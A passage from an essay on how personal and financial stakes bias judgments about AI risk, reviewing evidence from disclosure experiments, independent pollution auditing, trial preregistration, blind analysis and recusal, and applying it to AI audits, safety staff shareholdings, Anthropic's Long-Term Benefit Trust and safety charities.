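
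The score on a single forecast provides almost no evidence about bias. If wishful thinking has halved the engineer's odds, she will give a 20% chance to events that happen a third of the time. She would need about 80 separate forecasts like this for an 80% chance of detecting the error. A team can reach that number sooner by pooling its members' forecasts of different events, which also tests for a bias that the whole team shares. But a good score on two-year questions is only weak support for an estimate of extinction risk, since tournament participants' accuracy had no clear relationship with their estimates of that risk.

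### When the steps become rituals

A person can complete all five steps without thinking, especially if an employer or funder requires them. The table lists what an observer could look for.

| Step | How it becomes a ritual | How somebody could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down the estimate and stakes | The list mentions shares but never colleagues, and nobody updates it | A friend can quickly name a stake that is missing |
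| Arguing the other side | The writer picks objections that are easy to answer | An opponent wouldn't put their name to them |
| Imagining the stake reversed | The answer is always "I would think the same" | Nobody in the group has ever reported a difference |
| Making two-year forecasts | The questions are nearly certain, or have no bearing on the risk | Every forecast is above 95% or below 5%, or no result would change the main estimate |
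| Scoring | Misses get an excuse and then disappear | The list of scores is shorter than the list of forecasts |

Someone who goes through the steps and keeps the same estimate may have had a reasonable one to begin with. But if 30 people at a laboratory go through the steps every year and none of them ever raises their estimate of the risk, they are probably not seriously reconsidering it. The same is true of a campaign group whose members never lower theirs.

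A group can also test itself the way Mahoney tested reviewers. Someone writes two versions of an invented safety report, with the same methods but opposite results, and gives each member one version at random. The members then rate the methods. If a laboratory's staff give higher marks to the version in which the model behaved well, or a campaign's staff to the version in which it misbehaved, the exercises have not removed their bias.

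## Rules that keep stakes out of risk decisions

Institutions can reduce bias without relying on anyone's self-control, by changing who decides, who pays them and what they know when they decide. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, physics and pollution control, so applying these rules to AI takes some guesswork.

### Disclosure

The most common rule is that people should declare their stakes. This is easy to do, but it can make advice worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it on 147 students with jars of coins. Student advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to other students, who had seen it only briefly from a distance. Those students then guessed the value and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

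| What the adviser gained from | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but the guessers increased their discount by only about $2.70. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt free to exaggerate once the guesser had been warned. A shareholder who warns that he owns stock, or a campaigner who mentions his donors, could exaggerate for the same reasons.

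Readers also struggle to judge how much a conflict of interest should lower their trust in a study. In a trial that Leslie John and colleagues published in 2019, a medical journal showed randomly chosen reviewers the authors' conflicts of interest, and this made no difference to their ratings of 1,480 manuscripts. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found the opposite problem in 2012, when they gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company rather than the government had paid for the trial, even if the trial was rigorous.

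Disclosure works better when people can still avoid having a stake. In experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein in 2014, advisers who would have to disclose a conflict of interest often chose to avoid it. If AI companies had to publish their safety staff's shareholdings, the main benefit might be that some staff would sell.

Safety funders face the same limits. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation, and was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei. The disclosure was unusually frank, but readers couldn't tell from it what people without those ties would have decided.

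### Who chooses and pays the inspector

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and they normally choose and pay the auditors themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported a two-year experiment with a different system. It covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

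Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

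The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Much of the false reporting was probably deliberate, since so many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. But an auditor who doesn't depend on the factory also has less reason to deceive himself.

AI companies usually decide which outsiders may test their models and how much access to give them. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, but it has relied on companies to cooperate. Testers who don't need a company's money may therefore still need its goodwill, and those funded by donations also have to please their donors.

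Funders can also go undisclosed at first. In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Only weeks later did it disclose that OpenAI had paid for the set and could see most of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement.

### The Illinois audits

From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. It is the first American law to do so. The table compares the Act's rules with the experiment in Gujarat.

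| Gujarat | Illinois |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | The company chooses its auditor |
| Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool | The company pays, but can't make the payment depend on the result |
| Independent agencies repeated some measurements | The audit rules require no second check |
| Auditors earned a bonus for accuracy | The audit rules provide no such bonus |

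The Illinois audits therefore meet none of the four conditions in full. The law forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, so the auditor cannot own the company's shares. But an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract.

The auditor also checks only whether the company has followed its own plan for managing catastrophic risk and the law's other requirements, not whether its AI is safe. Because each company writes its own plan, it could pass by keeping weak promises. A company is also allowed to stop auditors from taking notes or removing documents, and to black out parts of the published report to protect trade secrets or security. The maximum fine for a repeated violation is $3 million, which is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

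Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, warns that few auditors will qualify at first. Accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes how other states are trying to build up the profession, with a new California register of AI auditors and a Virginia study of how to license them.

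A state with such a register could come much closer to the Gujarat system. It could charge developers a fee, assign auditors at random and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. But with so few developers and auditors, random assignment would soon pair the same ones again. AI also has no equivalent of a pollution meter, so two honest auditors could disagree about how dangerous a model is. Second checks would work best on narrower questions, such as whether the developer tested the same model that it released.

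### Fixing the test before seeing the result

Even an independent tester can choose which results to emphasise after seeing them. Medical researchers limit this by publicly registering a trial's main outcome before the trial starts. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported on 55 large trials funded by America's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard, 2 (8%) did.

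Registration may not explain the whole drop. Among other changes, patients' ordinary care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. Researchers also depart from their registrations. When Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals, only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as planned.

An AI company could register which tests it will run on a new model, how many times it will run them and what result would delay the release. Suppose a dangerous model passes a certain test 20% of the time. If the company can repeat the test five times and report the best result, the model has a 67% chance of passing:

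1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

The same arithmetic applies to a campaign group looking for bad behaviour. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of looking dangerous in any one scenario, a group that tries 20 scenarios has a 64% chance of finding at least one alarming result. Registration would require the group to report the other scenarios too.

The Illinois law achieves part of this by making companies publish how they define and assess dangerous capabilities. But a company may change its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could raise a threshold that its model has crossed.

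Physicists go further by hiding the result from the people analysing the data. Often a computer adds a secret number to the measurements, and the team removes it only after deciding how to handle errors and odd readings. At Stanford, William Fairbank believed he had found particles carrying a third of an electron's charge. Luis Alvarez suggested adding a hidden number to the data, and the blinded results didn't support the claim. Physicists adopted the method because they had seen measurements cluster suspiciously around earlier published values. Nobody has measured how much bias it removes on average.

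In 2010 a small group secretly inserted a false signal into the data of the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors, and the other scientists analysed it and drafted a paper before learning that the signal was fake. AI evaluators could do something similar. Someone outside the team would mix records of a company's new model with those of older models, including one deliberately trained to misbehave, and remove the names before the evaluators score all the records. This would show whether the evaluators can detect the planted problem, and make it harder for them to favour or condemn the company's model. They might still recognise a model by its style, and removing the names doesn't help if somebody has already left out the most revealing test.

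### Keeping people with a stake out of the vote

Recusal keeps people with a stake out of a decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve drugs, and many of those experts have worked for drug companies. Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed the votes of almost 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company behind the drug voted in that company's favour about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members with no ties. Members who also had ties to the company's competitors showed no such tendency.

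The odds were about 1.5 times as high, though selection could explain some of the difference. Recusal may also change fewer decisions than people expect. In an earlier study of FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004, Peter Lurie and colleagues calculated that excluding every member with a conflict would have made the votes less favourable to the drugs but would not have reversed the result of any meeting.

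Excluding experts can also make committees hard to fill. In 2007 Congress limited how many people with conflicts of interest could serve on FDA advisory committees, and in 2012 it removed the limit after complaints that the agency was struggling to find members. Recusal would be even harder at an AI company, because nearly everyone who understands its newest model may own shares in the company. The company could let those employees present evidence and answer questions, then leave the decision to people without shares. Someone whose career depends on AI being dangerous should likewise be able to testify to a government panel but not vote on it.

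### Whether safety staff should own shares

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of AI risk appeared earlier, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He wrote that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Critics on an online forum asked why he was then willing to accept shares in Anthropic.

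They argued that anyone who judges whether a system is safe should not lose a fortune by finding that it isn't. The evidence will probably be ambiguous when it matters most, and decent people can then talk themselves into the convenient answer. Even if owning shares doesn't affect a particular employee's judgment, the public can't know that, so an evaluator who owns none is easier to trust.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict is real. Shares could bias his beliefs, and even if he saw the facts clearly, they could give him a reason to act against the world's interests. He still planned to accept them for the time being and keep reviewing the decision. He mentioned the good he could do by donating the money, his own security, his family and his freedom to choose later work. The last point has some merit, because an employee with savings can afford to resign, but diversified savings provide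 the same freedom without depending on the company's share price.

Another Anthropic employee thought their shares hardly affected their judgment. They never noticed thinking about the shares when they argued for something that would cost the company money, and they thought living in Berkeley or San Francisco distorted people's views at least ten times as much. A critic replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the earlier experiment with paid advisers supports this. Even if the employee is right about Berkeley, that is no reason to leave the bias from shares in place.

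The same employee's better argument was that refusing shares would remove the private stake but leave almost all of the charitable one. Colleagues with similar values already hold far larger sums that they intend to donate, so the employee's favourite causes would benefit from Anthropic's success either way. The employee had considered giving up the shares anyway, so that at least one person at the company would be visibly free of that bias in a crisis.

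Owning shares can make an evaluator's warning more persuasive to colleagues, because she is speaking against her own interest. Outsiders are less likely to be persuaded, because many assume such warnings are advertising.

A company could pay its evaluators in cash instead of shares. For example, an evaluator who earns $300,000 in salary and $300,000 a year in shares could receive $600,000 in cash. A bad test result that lowered the share price would then cost her no money, though she could still lose her job. Carlsmith distinguished this from paying safety staff less, which would make their jobs less attractive than building more capable models and might drive away good researchers who also care about money.

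Paying staff in cash has drawbacks too. They would miss out if the shares soared, and they could still buy shares now that the company is public. A workable rule would forbid such purchases and let existing staff exchange their shares for a broad fund. Nobody has tested whether such a rule changes safety judgments. But it would be fairly cheap if it covered only the few dozen people whose findings can delay a release, and it would reassure the public somewhat even if the bias turned out to be small.

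### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic already gives some power to people without shares. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors, and according to Anthropic, the trustees hold no equity and don't share in the profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually a majority. The trust now has the right to appoint four of seven.

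That removes one obvious stake from the people who choose most of the board, but these trustees don't make the company's daily decisions. The founders also keep their slim majority of votes on general shareholder matters (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Outsiders have long doubted that Anthropic's Trust could withstand a serious dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the flotation, argues that shareholders could apparently overrule or change it, under terms the company hadn't published. Some of those terms are now clearer. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the Trust requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority shareholder vote. If that vote works like an ordinary one, the founders could provide the majority themselves, so the Trust's real protection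 is that any one founder can refuse consent.

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said on the day the company went public that it would take as long as safety required and would not give in to business pressure.

A trust can also lose influence without being abolished. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that in October 2026, before the flotation, one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive normally broke any tie. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

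OpenAI's history shows how hard such powers are to use. In November 2023 its board, which answered to a charity and not to investors, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave, and investors also pressed for his return. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The staff may have sincerely thought the board was wrong, but the directors, who had no shares, were still unable to enforce their decision against people who did.

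### Dustin Moskovitz and the safety charities

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic and is the biggest funder of AI safety charities. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz says that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

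The transfer makes it hard to argue that he defends Anthropic to enrich himself, and his call to slow down also goes against the non-profit's interests. But like employees who pledge their shares, he may still want the share price to rise. His spokesman declined to name the non-profit, so outsiders can't check who controls it or whether it funds groups that assess Anthropic.

Safety charities therefore need rules as much as companies do. A charity that receives AI shares could sell them at once. A foundation could promise several years of funding before a study begins, whatever the study finds. It could also keep staff with friends or partners at an AI company out of decisions that affect that company. If a campaign group wants a model tested for dangers, an independent body could choose and pay the testers, as in Gujarat, so that their income doesn't depend on finding a danger.

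Limiting how much a charity takes from one donor would be more expensive. Suppose a charity has a budget of $5 million, of which $3.5 million comes from one foundation. If it may take no more than 30% of its income from any single source and can't find new donors, it can accept only about $640,000 from the foundation, and its budget would shrink to about $2.1 million. A charity might reasonably decide that its independence isn't worth losing more than half its staff, but it should then expect readers to discount its estimates.

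### Choosing among the rules

| Rule | Stake it addresses | Evidence | Cost | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Any stake a person can list | Several randomised experiments, with mixed results | Very low | Exaggerating to offset the discount, or leaving out friends |
| Independent choice and payment of auditors, with second checks | An auditor's wish to please the client | Strong for pollution, untested in AI | Moderate, and few auditors qualify | Restricting access, or writing weak standards to audit |
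| Advance registration | Wanting a particular result | Moderate, from before-and-after comparisons | Low, with less freedom to adapt | Running private tests first, or changing the threshold |
| Blind analysis | Wanting a particular result | Long use in physics, but no measured average effect | Time, and a separate team to keep the secret | Recognising a model by its style |
| Recusal | Shares, fees and close relationships | Moderate, from voting records | Lost expertise | Lobbying colleagues before the vote |
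| Cash pay for safety staff | Shares | Untested | Higher cash wages, and staff forgo gains | Buying shares through relatives |
| Giving shares to a non-profit | Personal wealth | Untested | The owner's fortune | Keeping control of the non-profit |
| Trustees without shares | Directors' dependence on shareholders | Weak, from a few cases | Slower decisions | Leaving seats empty, or dissolving the trust |
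| Multi-year grants and limits on single donors | A charity's need to please its funder | Untested | Smaller budgets | Splitting one donor's money among several funds |

A company or charity that can make only one major change should probably stop choosing and paying its own evaluators, because that rule has the best evidence and applies equally to both sides. Registering the tests as well would take little extra effort.

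These rules cannot remove every personal stake. Everyone who decides about AI has a life at stake, and may hope to live for centuries or fear dying in a catastrophe. Some people find meaning in building AI or in stopping it, and those who made famous predictions would be embarrassed to abandon them. Friendships continue after people recuse themselves from a decision. Some financial stake also remains, because most pension funds own shares in technology companies.

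An institution can at least avoid appointing people who all have the same stake. A panel that includes a transhumanist, a campaigner and several people who had taken no public position on AI before joining will still have biases, but those biases are less likely to favor the same conclusion. Secret ballots would also let members vote against their friends without having to explain why.
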